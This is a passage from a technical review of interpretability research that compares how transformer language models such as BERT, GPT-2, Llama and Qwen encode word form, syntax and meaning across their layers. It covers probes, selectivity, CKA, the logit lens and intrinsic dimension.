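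The same reasoning applies to each layer, since every layer computes its output from the one below. With perfect probes on whole sentences, a layer profile would be flat. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would provide insights only about language, and that researchers who want to estimate this information should use the most powerful probe they can.

The theorem assumes that no two inputs end up with the same hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved this for GPT-type models with standard components and training, except in cases with zero probability. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no two prompts with the same final vector, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states. The proof doesn't cover BERT, but it makes the assumption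 look safe.

The theorem is very probably right, but layer profiles are still useful. The theorem concerns whole sentences, and the vector at one position can still gain information, as when attention carries the plural number of "keys" into the vector for "cabinet". More importantly, mutual information ignores how hard information is to extract. A message in an unbreakable code contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it.

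Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease. One candidate is usable information, which limits the reader to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of simple probes:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the uncertainty that remains with the best probe in the family. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) notes that reversibly scrambling the hidden states leaves mutual information unchanged but destroys usable information. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) points out that computation can also create usable information. A layer that unscrambles something therefore contributes by this measure. Kunz and Kuhlmann interpret their gains in these terms.

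Under this reply, layer profiles are still valid, but they mean something narrower. A rise at layer 6 means that the property became easier for a certain kind of probe to read, and a different kind might produce a rise elsewhere. The rise doesn't show whether the model's next layer reads the property in the same way as the probe.

### Floors, ceilings and a test without probes

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a probe can reach from simple inputs alone, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The normalised score is

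$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In one test, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. On a different kind of data, the raw probe score for an important quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about that quantity. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the normalised score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower raw score was not a sign that the model represented the quantity less well.

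This correction would help with claims about how much a model encodes, but it can't correct the processing order. For a given task and dataset, the floor and ceiling are the same at every layer, so the peak stays at the same layer. The expected layer doesn't change either, because the correction scales all the gains by the same factor.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) partly supports the old order without using probes. Penn also co-wrote the 2022 critique. The paper compares the lengths and directions of the token vectors within a text. It calls a token a repelling magnet if vectors pointing in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT and four other models, the repelling magnets are mostly function words such as "the" and "of". In BERT's late layers, most magnets are attracting.

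They then trained BERT further for specific tasks and replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros. Removing repelling magnets at layer 1 cut part-of-speech accuracy to 7%, compared with 74% after removing the same number of random tokens. For judging whether a text is positive or negative, the figures were 61% and 78%. At layer 12, removing attracting magnets cut accuracy on this second task to 70%, compared with 90% for random tokens, but had little effect on part-of-speech accuracy.

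These results avoid the objection that a probe learned the task, and they fit the idea that syntax comes early and semantics late. But a model can usually recognise a function word from the word alone, so finding function words in the early layers doesn't show that BERT analyses sentence structure there. The experiments that removed magnets covered only two tasks, neither of which involved dependencies, semantic roles or coreference. They support a difference between BERT's early and late layers but don't test the order of the steps in between.

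## Layer-by-layer studies of newer models and more languages

Most of the evidence for and against a processing order comes from BERT. Most later language models are much larger and, unlike BERT, use only the text before each word. BERT-base has 110 million parameters (adjustable weights), while Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, has 8 billion. Researchers have found some of BERT's layer profiles in the newer models too, but information about word identity fades differently in several of them, and GPT-2 doesn't seem to build syntax trees in the same order as BERT.

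### The word and its form

The broadest comparison is Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), also titled *Echoes of BERT*. It examines each word's lemma, or dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked", and its inflection, which "walked" shares with "jumped". It covers 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, and six languages: English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

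The labels came from Universal Dependencies, a set of text collections in many languages that share an annotation scheme. At each layer, Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a small neural network with 64 hidden units to predict each property. Inflection has only a few categories, but there were thousands of possible lemmas. The table shows how often linear probes found the correct English lemma at five depths.

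| Model | Start (%) | One quarter (%) | Halfway (%) | Three quarters (%) | Last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
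| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

In every model, probes identified lemmas less accurately at the last layer than at the start. Their accuracy on inflection hardly changed with depth. Across the 20 models tested on English, linear probes labelled between 89.7% and 98.2% of inflections correctly at all five depths. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, made little difference. In the four model families with the largest models, lemma accuracy differed by less than six percentage points between the original and tuned versions.

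This partly agrees with older work on BERT. *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages* (2020) concluded that the middle layers may represent inflection best. Li and Subramani's figures for BERT-base also peak in the middle, at 97.7%, but the first and last values are 93.4% and 95.1%. Calling this curve flat or peaked is largely a matter of taste, and a four-point gain is a poor reason to assign inflection to particular layers.

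Li and Subramani emphasise how similar the models are, but lemma accuracy changes very differently across them. In DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, it falls by 60 points between the start and the last layer, while in Llama it falls by less than 12. In Gemma and Qwen, it drops until about halfway and then partly recovers, which doesn't happen in BERT or GPT-2. Word identity fades with depth in the models as a group, but this overall trend is a poor guide to layers 13 to 20 of Gemma.

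Some of the difference between BERT and Llama may come from the probes. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries and BERT-base's have 768, so a linear probe on Llama has many more weights for memorising words. At the last layer, the probe on Llama is 24 points more accurate than the one on BERT-base for real lemmas, but also 23 points more accurate for random labels. Vector length can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa's vectors are longer than BERT-base's and its lemma accuracy falls further.

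### What the flat curve hides

Results with random labels also change how the flat curve for inflection should be interpreted. Li and Subramani repeated their tests with the random word labels of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and reported selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. The random-label figures below are the published accuracy minus the published selectivity.

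| Linear probe for inflection | Start (%) | One quarter (%) | Halfway (%) | Last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, real labels | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 95.1 |
| BERT-base, random labels | 58.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real labels | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random labels | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 46.5 |

At the start of Llama, the probe does almost as well with random labels as with real ones. It can probably label "keys" as plural because it recognises the word, just as it can learn a random label for it, such as "adverb". A quarter of the way through the layers, memorising is much harder, yet the probe labels inflection better than at the start. It must now rely more on something that plural nouns have in common. So although the accuracy curve is flat, the probe succeeds for different reasons at different layers.

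Li and Subramani's results during training support the same conclusion. They probed copies of Pythia 6.9B saved during training, starting from the first step, when a model has learned almost nothing. Inflection accuracy was high in all the copies, but selectivity rose with training. High inflection accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about grammar. Lemma accuracy fell during training, which Li and Subramani attribute to the model moving away from surface forms.

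They also used selectivity to compare the two kinds of probe. If a small network can read a property that a linear probe can't, the layer may encode it in a way that no weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover. They first measured this as the network's accuracy minus the linear probe's accuracy. The newest version of the paper uses the difference in selectivity instead:

$$\text{gap}_\ell = \left(\mathrm{Acc}^{\text{network}}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}^{\text{network}}_{\text{random}}\right) - \left(\mathrm{Acc}^{\text{linear}}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}^{\text{linear}}_{\text{random}}\right)$$

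where all the accuracies refer to layer $\ell$. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions, as they do for lemmas halfway through BERT-base:

| Probe | Real lemmas (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66.5 | 53.1 | 13.4 |
| Network | 80.8 | 73.9 | 6.9 |
| Difference | +14.3 | +20.8 | −6.5 |

Judged by accuracy alone, BERT seems to encode much of the lemma nonlinearly, but the network improves even more on the random labels, so it may just be better at memorizing. In English, the selectivity gap is near zero or negative in most models and layers, for both lemmas and inflection. The paper's abstract still describes lexical information as increasingly nonlinear in later layers, which fits the accuracies much better than the selectivities.

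The network is also not always the more powerful probe. It has to compress each vector into 64 units before choosing among thousands of lemmas. On the last layer of GPT-2 small, it finds only 7.5% of lemmas, while the linear probe finds 53.0%. Since the linear probe can find the information, a gap like this reflects the network's design or training, not how GPT-2 encodes words.

### Languages other than English

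For the other five languages, Li and Subramani used multilingual models and the Goldfish models, which share the same design and amount of training text but are each trained on only one language. The table compares lemma accuracy for linear probes on the multilingual Qwen2.5 7B and on the Goldfish model for each language.

| Language | Qwen, start (%) | Qwen, one quarter (%) | Qwen, last (%) | Goldfish, start (%) | Goldfish, one quarter (%) | Goldfish, last (%) |
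|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.6 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 92.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 |
| Chinese | 88.3 | 98.3 | 77.6 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 75.1 |
| French | 54.1 | 94.3 | 71.4 | 88.8 | 81.3 | 61.9 |
| German | 48.0 | 94.2 | 65.1 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 |
| Russian | 31.5 | 96.0 | 69.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 63.1 |

The decline from the first quarter to the last layer occurs in all five languages, but the start is very different. In Qwen, probes find fewer than a third of Russian lemmas at the start and 96% a quarter of the way up.

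The likely reason is how the model splits words. When a word consists of several tokens, Li and Subramani's probes receive only the last token's vector. If a model splits the Russian word "ключами" ("with keys") into "ключ" ("key") and the ending "ами", that vector contains only the ending at the start, and attention has to bring in the rest of the word. This would explain why the same starting vectors are much better for inflection, at 85% in Russian. It would also explain why the Russian Goldfish model starts near 90% for lemmas, since a vocabulary built for Russian alone should split fewer Russian words.

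If so, the early layers of a multilingual model do work that doesn't appear in English profiles, because English words are more often a single token. The curve for inflection, which is flat in English, is also less flat in other languages. In German, probe scores on Qwen rise from 74.4% to 94.9% over the first quarter of the layers.

Selectivity for lemmas also varies widely between languages. For linear probes on Chinese, it stays within half a point of zero at every depth, while for Russian it reaches 22 points in Qwen. Chinese words hardly inflect, so nearly every word is its own lemma, and learning the real labels is the same task as learning random ones. The low selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the models encode less about Chinese words. In Russian, one lemma covers many forms, and a probe can benefit if the model places those forms close together.

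Turkish, which builds long words from chains of suffixes, is the hardest of the six languages. Linear lemma accuracy falls from about 95% to 25% in the worst case, and inflection accuracy is between 85% and 92%. Turkish is also the main exception to the negative gaps. In several model families, the network is more selective for lemmas than the linear probe, which would not have shown up in a study of linear encoding in English alone.

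### Dimensions and steering

Li and Subramani also asked how many directions in a layer's vectors account for most of the variation between words. In BERT, Gemma and Llama, the variation is spread over many directions. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of it.

A linear probe on the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B still labels 95.9% of inflections correctly, so these layers retain grammatical information. Li and Subramani trace the small number of dominant directions to a few entries with very large values, which reach about 8,000 in this model, compared with 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama. If one entry varies by thousands and the rest vary by about one, that entry accounts for nearly all the variation, but the grammatical information can still be in the others. The number of dominant directions is therefore a poor measure of how much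 linguistic information a layer holds.

Their last experiment tried to change a word's apparent inflection. For a category $i$, such as plural nouns, they took the average hidden state $\mu_i$ and subtracted a multiple of the average for the other categories:

$$s_i = \mu_i - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C| - 1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mu_j$$

Here $C$ is the set of categories, and $\lambda$, which ranged from 1 to 100, sets how strongly the vector pushes away from the alternatives. Adding this steering vector to the hidden states of 1,000 test words changed the predicted category in 98% to 100% of cases at all layers in most models. The exception was DeBERTa, where the success rate dropped suddenly about three quarters of the way up the layers.

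These figures are less impressive than they look, because the predictions came from the linear probe, not the language model. A linear probe assigns categories by position along certain directions, so a large enough push along those directions will change its prediction whether or not the model uses them. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect on the models' output. The experiment confirms that the categories lie in consistent directions, which the probes had already suggested, but it doesn't show whether changing the representation of "keys" from plural to singular would make Llama write "is".

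### Wording that fades and returns

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the exact input token from its hidden state, using models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, among others. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, rose again, then fell near the output. The lemma probes produced a similar curve in Gemma and Qwen, so the recovery of word identity in those models' later layers may not be a quirk of that method.

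They also tested whether a layer places sentences together because of their meaning or their wording. Each test item has three texts: an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $q$ that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. For "The guard opened the door", a paraphrase might be "The watchman unlocked the entrance" and a distractor "The guard closed the door". A layer passes if

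$$d_\ell(a, p) < \min\{d_\ell(a, q),\; d_\ell(p, q)\}$$

where $d_\ell$ is the distance between two sentence vectors at layer $\ell$, after scaling them to the same length. In most of their tests, Rizwan and colleagues obtained a sentence vector either by averaging the token vectors or by taking the last one.

Errors caused by shared words became less common in later layers but never disappeared, even in models trained specifically to compare meanings. Those models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but did poorly when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

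Errors of this kind were frequent in the middle layers, where one might expect them to be rarest because the words themselves are hardest to recover. Performance on several standard tests of sentence meaning, including classification and retrieval, rose, dipped at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth, and then recovered. Other tests had no such dip. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that models do not progress smoothly from words to meaning.

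That conclusion is reasonable, but the sentence test doesn't measure memory for words alone. "The guard opened the door" and "The guard closed the door" have the same grammar and almost the same context at every position. Their vectors would be close at any layer that represented only grammatical structure. Many earlier studies find that syntax is easiest to read in the middle layers, so some of the errors there may occur because sentences share a structure. The researchers did not test syntax in the same models, so this is a guess.

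Their practical tests are easier to interpret. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality that relies on a model's hidden states, scored a misleading text with overlapping words at least as high as the correct summary in 64% of cases. In another test, they edited a model to change one fact and then asked about unrelated facts. The model's top answer changed for 57% of questions worded like the edited one and for 49% of those worded differently. Wording clearly affects the model's answers, but most of these changes probably have other causes, since they were almost as common when the wording differed.

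### Building a tree in BERT and GPT-2

Unlike these two studies, *Derivational Probing*, presented at the CoNLL conference on language learning in 2025, follows the syntax tree, which was central to the 2019 picture. It applies Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to different parts of the tree. The top-level structure links the main verb to the words that depend directly on it, and the smaller structures link words inside phrases, such as the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the link between "keys" and "are" is part of the top level, while the link between "the" and "cabinet" belongs to a smaller structure.

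The researchers trained probes on 40,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, using trees from an automatic parser. Following Tenney, Das and Pavlick, they gave each probe the layers up to a certain point. They scored the probes by the share of links they got right, and used these scores to calculate the expected layer for each part of the tree.

In both sizes of BERT, the top-level structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types tested. The paper calls this order bottom-up because phrases take shape before the clause that contains them. In both sizes of GPT-2, however, the expected layers for phrases and the top level were close together, which suggests that the two develop in parallel.

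Distance between words may confound the result for BERT. Links to the main verb usually span more words than links inside a phrase, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that the expected layer for dependencies in BERT rises with distance. Repeating the comparison with links of equal length would control for this. But distance alone can't explain why GPT-2 has no clear order on the same kinds of sentences. Most current models work from left to right like GPT-2, so it is risky to assume that the order in BERT holds for transformers in general.

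The study also connects layer profiles with individual successes and failures, which is rare. The researchers gave BERT 1,000 pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". They compared the expected layers when BERT ranked the correct verb higher with those when it did not. In the failures, the top-level structure formed earlier than in the successes for BERT-base, but later for BERT-large. The researchers suggest that there is a best time to connect the subject with the verb, and that connecting them too early or too late causes errors.

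The evidence for this is thin. BERT-base was right on 984 of 1,000 pairs and BERT-large on 983, so the comparison rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other. The published error bars show variation across training runs of the probe, not across sentences. Because the effect goes in opposite directions in the two models, either an "optimal timing" or chance could explain it.

The paper's two example failures are also unusual. One is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". Both nouns are plural, so matching the verb to the nearest noun would have given the right answer and can't explain BERT-base's error. An average over failures may therefore combine several kinds of error, and the timing of the top-level structure might not have caused any of them.

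### Forty sentences and two models

Small samples are a greater problem in a layer-by-layer study of figurative language by Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026). They compared 20 ordinary sentences, such as "the dog is outside", with 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet", and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. In Llama, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16. In Gemma, it peaked at 85% at the input and fell close to chance by the last layer. They conclude that models of equal size organise linguistic information in fundamentally different ways.

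That may be true, but 85% of 40 sentences is 34. More importantly, the input layer has no context, so a probe that reaches 85% there can't be detecting that "bite the bullet" means something other than its words suggest. It must be using the words themselves. The two sets of sentences therefore probably differ in vocabulary, and the probes at higher layers could use the same shortcut.

The decline in Gemma may also have a technical explanation. Bollepally and colleagues gave each probe only the 15 entries of the hidden state that contributed most to the variation between sentences. The entries that vary most need not contain the linguistic information, as the enormous values in Qwen illustrate. The researchers' other measure, the distance between the average vectors of the two groups, was largest in Gemma's last hidden layer before the output, where their probes did poorly. Llama and Gemma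 may well process idioms differently across their layers, but establishing this would take many more sentences with matched vocabulary.

### Counting 337 articles

To deal with small and conflicting studies, Graichen and colleagues searched for research on syntax in transformer language models up to July 2025. They found 636 candidates and kept 337 articles with 3,074 separate results. Earlier reviews had mostly described selected papers. Graichen and colleagues instead recorded 32 properties of each article, including its models, languages, methods and conclusions.

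The evidence is narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and its variants account for another 28%. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. Only 13% of the studies compare models that read in both directions, like BERT, with models that read from left to right, like GPT-2, though *Derivational Probing* found differences between those two.

Across 56 studies, Graichen and colleagues found that probes for syntax most often do best in the middle layers, though they note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently. The agreement is still informative because it spans many teams and several kinds of probe. But the studies are not independent tests of how transformers work, and if most of them examined BERT in English, often with the same annotated texts, they mainly confirm that the pattern holds for BERT.

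Positive findings about syntax are even more common than agreement about layers. Of 147 studies with probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Of 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues warn that publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often than negative ones, may have raised these figures.

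A made-up example shows how large the effect of unpublished failures could be. Suppose researchers carry out 100 probing studies, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. If they publish all the successes but only ten of the failures, 60 of the 70 published studies (86%) are successes. That record would look almost exactly like the actual published record, even though 40% of the attempts failed. Nobody knows how many failed probing studies remain unpublished, so counting the published ones can't rule this out.

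A low bar for success may matter more than missing failures. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did nearly as well on an untrained network as on ELMo, so a study without a strong baseline could hardly fail. One sign of this problem in the review is that the share of successful probing studies hardly differs between types of grammar, while the results of testing what models prefer depend heavily on the type. On BLiMP, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, median accuracy is above 85% for all types of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers and the interpretation of pronouns. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably measure how well a model represents syntax or whether it uses it.

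Counting also gives every study equal weight, so a paper with 40 sentences and two models counts as much as one with 25 models and six languages. Combining the actual scores is better. Graichen and colleagues combined 1,557 accuracy figures from 76 studies in 113 languages and found that accuracy rises by about seven percentage points with each step on a five-level scale of how much digital support a language has. A single study can still dominate, since one paper supplied 77% of the figures for agreement. The review best establishes which questions researchers have neglected, because publication bias can't explain the shortage of work on other languages and models.

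It also identifies two gaps in method. Only 19% of the studies intervene in a model to test what its internal states do, while the rest just observe them. Most studies of internal mechanisms analyse fully trained models at a global level. Graichen and colleagues call for more work on how syntactic knowledge develops during training and how local and global representations and mechanisms are connected.

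The review uses "local" and "global" to mean small and large parts of a model, so its call to connect the two is not quite a call to connect single predictions with general statements. A researcher could use averages over thousands of sentences to link a neuron to the residual stream and still not know whether that neuron helped to produce "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

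## Comparing layers without linguistic labels

A probe can only find a property that the researcher chose in advance, and its accuracy depends on the labels, the test sentences and the probe's design. Researchers can avoid some of these choices by comparing the hidden states of different layers directly. They measure how similar two layers are, how many independent ways a layer's hidden states vary, or which next word a layer would predict. Most of these methods detect a change somewhere in the middle of the model, though the exact location varies by method. The methods alone can't show whether the change involves grammar or meaning.

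### Similarity between layers

Comparing two layers entry by entry wouldn't work, because the same information can lie along different directions in each. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead compares the patterns that many inputs form. Let each row of the matrix $X$ be the hidden state of one input at one layer, and let the same row of $Y$ be the hidden state of that input at another layer. After subtracting the average of every column, the linear version of CKA is

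$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{T} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{T} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the inputs form the same pattern at both layers, apart from rotation and overall scale. It is 0 if nothing in one pattern correlates with anything in the other.

Here is an invented example with four words and three layers:

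| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| keys | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| door | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| doors | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Layer 1 separates keys from doors, layer 3 separates singular from plural, and layer 2 does both. The formula gives $16 / (4 \times \sqrt{32}) \approx 0.71$ for layers 1 and 2, the same score for layers 2 and 3, and 0 for layers 1 and 3. The CKA scores correctly show that layer 2 shares information with each of the other layers, but the score is 0.71 whether that information is the noun's identity or its number.

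*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the layers of GPT-2, Pythia and other models in this way. The scores showed blocks of neighbouring layers with similar hidden states. Some similarity between neighbours is inevitable, since each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The boundaries between blocks are more informative because they suggest that the processing changes there.

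Researchers disagree about how well CKA works on large models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) avoids it because earlier studies found that it gave very weak signals for high-dimensional vectors. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) tried CKA and two other common measures, and only CKA gave interpretable results. Both teams prefer to find each input's closest neighbour at one layer and check how highly it ranks among that input's neighbours at another layer.

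### Predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, translates an intermediate hidden state into a prediction. Normally a model applies its output matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it after layer $\ell$ instead:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final layer normalisation, and $p_\ell$ gives a probability for every next token. In the running example, a researcher could apply the lens to the hidden state of "cabinet" after each layer and see where "are" becomes more probable than "is".

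A bad prediction at an early layer is hard to interpret. The layer may lack the information, or it may hold it along directions that $W_U$ doesn't read. Belrose and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a trained variant, the tuned lens, which first adjusts the hidden state:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training keeps the model's weights frozen and chooses one matrix $A_\ell$ and one vector $b_\ell$ for each layer to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. These additions correct for differences in direction between layers, but they bring back a problem with probes, because some of the success may come from what the added component learned.

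Lad and colleagues used the plain logit lens to measure the entropy of each layer's prediction in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many words. It stayed high through the early and middle layers and began to fall around the midpoint. Linear probes for word sense, which had to tell the "bank" of a river from a "bank" that someone robbed, did best in the middle layers. Information about meaning was therefore easy to read before the hidden states supported a confident prediction.

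From this and other evidence, they proposed four stages of inference:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | joining tokens into words and names | attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | building up information about meaning and context | probes improve while predictions stay uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | turning that information into candidate next words | entropy falls, and neurons that promote particular words become common |
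| Residual sharpening | removing unsuitable candidates | neurons that suppress words become common |

Neurons that promote words are most common at about 85% of a model's depth. After that, neurons that suppress words are more common. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the last stage "residual calibration", which is a better name because the last layers don't always sharpen the prediction. In some Pythia models, entropy rises again in these layers, which means the prediction becomes less certain.

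Lad and colleagues also skipped single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models still predicted the same next word in 72% to 95% of cases, although skipping the first layer severely damaged predictions in every model. The robustness of the middle layers fits the blocks found with CKA, since layers that do similar work may partly replace each other. It fits a strict pipeline less well, because swapping two layers should do much more damage if every layer depended on the finished output of the one below.

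The stages describe averages over a million tokens, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide effects on particular kinds of token. A prediction the model can make from the previous word alone might settle in a much earlier layer than the choice of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers could apply the logit lens to each prediction separately and count how many follow the average pattern.

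### Intrinsic dimension

A hidden state may have thousands of entries, but they don't all vary independently. The intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states is the number of independent quantities needed to describe how they vary. A curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it takes three coordinates to locate a point on it in a room.

Researchers can estimate this number from distances between neighbours. For each input $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. The higher the dimension, the more room there is just beyond the nearest neighbour, so the second one tends to be only slightly farther away. In the simplest case, the estimate from $N$ inputs is

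$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

The dimension is about 2 if a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 65% farther away than its nearest, and about 10 if it is only 10.5% farther. Cheng and colleagues used a version that also includes more distant neighbours, because noise can distort the smallest distances.

They examined five models with 32 layers each, including Llama 3 and Pythia, and took the hidden state of the last token in each of thousands of 20-token passages. These vectors have 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension rose to a clear peak that began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to 23.

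The peak was much smaller when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and untrained models didn't have one, so it reflects something the models learned about ordered text. Passages that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart at the input, which suggests that the peak layers no longer group texts by their surface form. However, Cheng and colleagues needed probes to connect the peak with language. Probes for syntax and meaning did poorly before the peak and fairly well from about that point on.

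Other properties of text may also affect the intrinsic dimension. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the dimension correlates with the variety of word sequences and with how predictable the words are, so a peak alone is poor evidence that a layer analyses grammar.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, seem to have found the opposite of a peak. They measured how evenly the token vectors of a single prompt spread over different directions. If $p_i$ is the share of their total squared length that lies along the $i$-th main direction, the entropy is

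$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$S$ is 1.39 when the four shares are equal, but 0.17 when one share is 97% and the other three are 1% each. This entropy stayed high in BERT but dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as compression.

Both results can be right. Intrinsic dimension depends on how the last tokens of different passages vary, including along directions where the variation is small. Prompt entropy depends on the tokens within one passage, and a single very long vector among them can lower it. Li and Subramani's count of dominant directions had a similar weakness. A claim that the middle layers "compress" or "expand" language therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the measure.

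Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training a model to predict the next item. They found a similar dip in an image model that predicts the next patch of a picture, but not in four image models trained in other ways. However, the curve was much flatter for Mamba, a language model that also predicts the next word but isn't a transformer, so the design of the model must matter too.

### The most useful layers and the largest changes

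Researchers also compare layers by using each one for practical tasks with non-linguistic labels, such as sorting texts by topic. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This may be because the last layers specialise in choosing the next word, which is of little use for classifying a text.

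Several measures that need no labels, including entropy, correlated with the task scores across the layers of one Pythia model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has only 24 layers and any two smooth curves that bend in the middle will correlate. Rizwan and colleagues also found that scores on some tests of sentence meaning dipped in the middle layers, so those layers aren't best for everything.

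In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) examined where inside a layer to take the vector, a question most studies skip. They trained linear classifiers at eight points inside the layers of nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, using 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. The best layers were near 70% of the model's depth in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

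These figures apply to the normalised vector that the MLP receives. Most layer profiles use the residual stream instead. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the residual stream after the last layer.

| Where the classifier reads | Average change (points) | Range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at 60% of the depth | +0.5 | −1.1 to +1.3 |
| Normalised input to the MLP at 60% of the depth | +2.4 | +2.0 to +3.5 |
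| Best layer and point for each model | +2.9 | +2.0 to +4.1 |

Moving to 60% of the depth helps little unless the researcher also changes the point inside the layer where the vectors are read. This is possibly because Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and without normalisation a few very long vectors can dominate that average. They also chose 60% after seeing the results for these tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. Their study suggests that layer profiles in general can depend on this apparently technical choice of where to read the vectors.

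The most useful layer need not be where a model changes most. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, followed the same texts through the layers of 31 models. Twenty-five of these were embedders, which turn texts into vectors so that a computer can compare them, and six were ordinary language models. They treated the layers as points on a path and measured where the path bends most sharply. They also measured how many neighbours each text keeps from one layer to the next:

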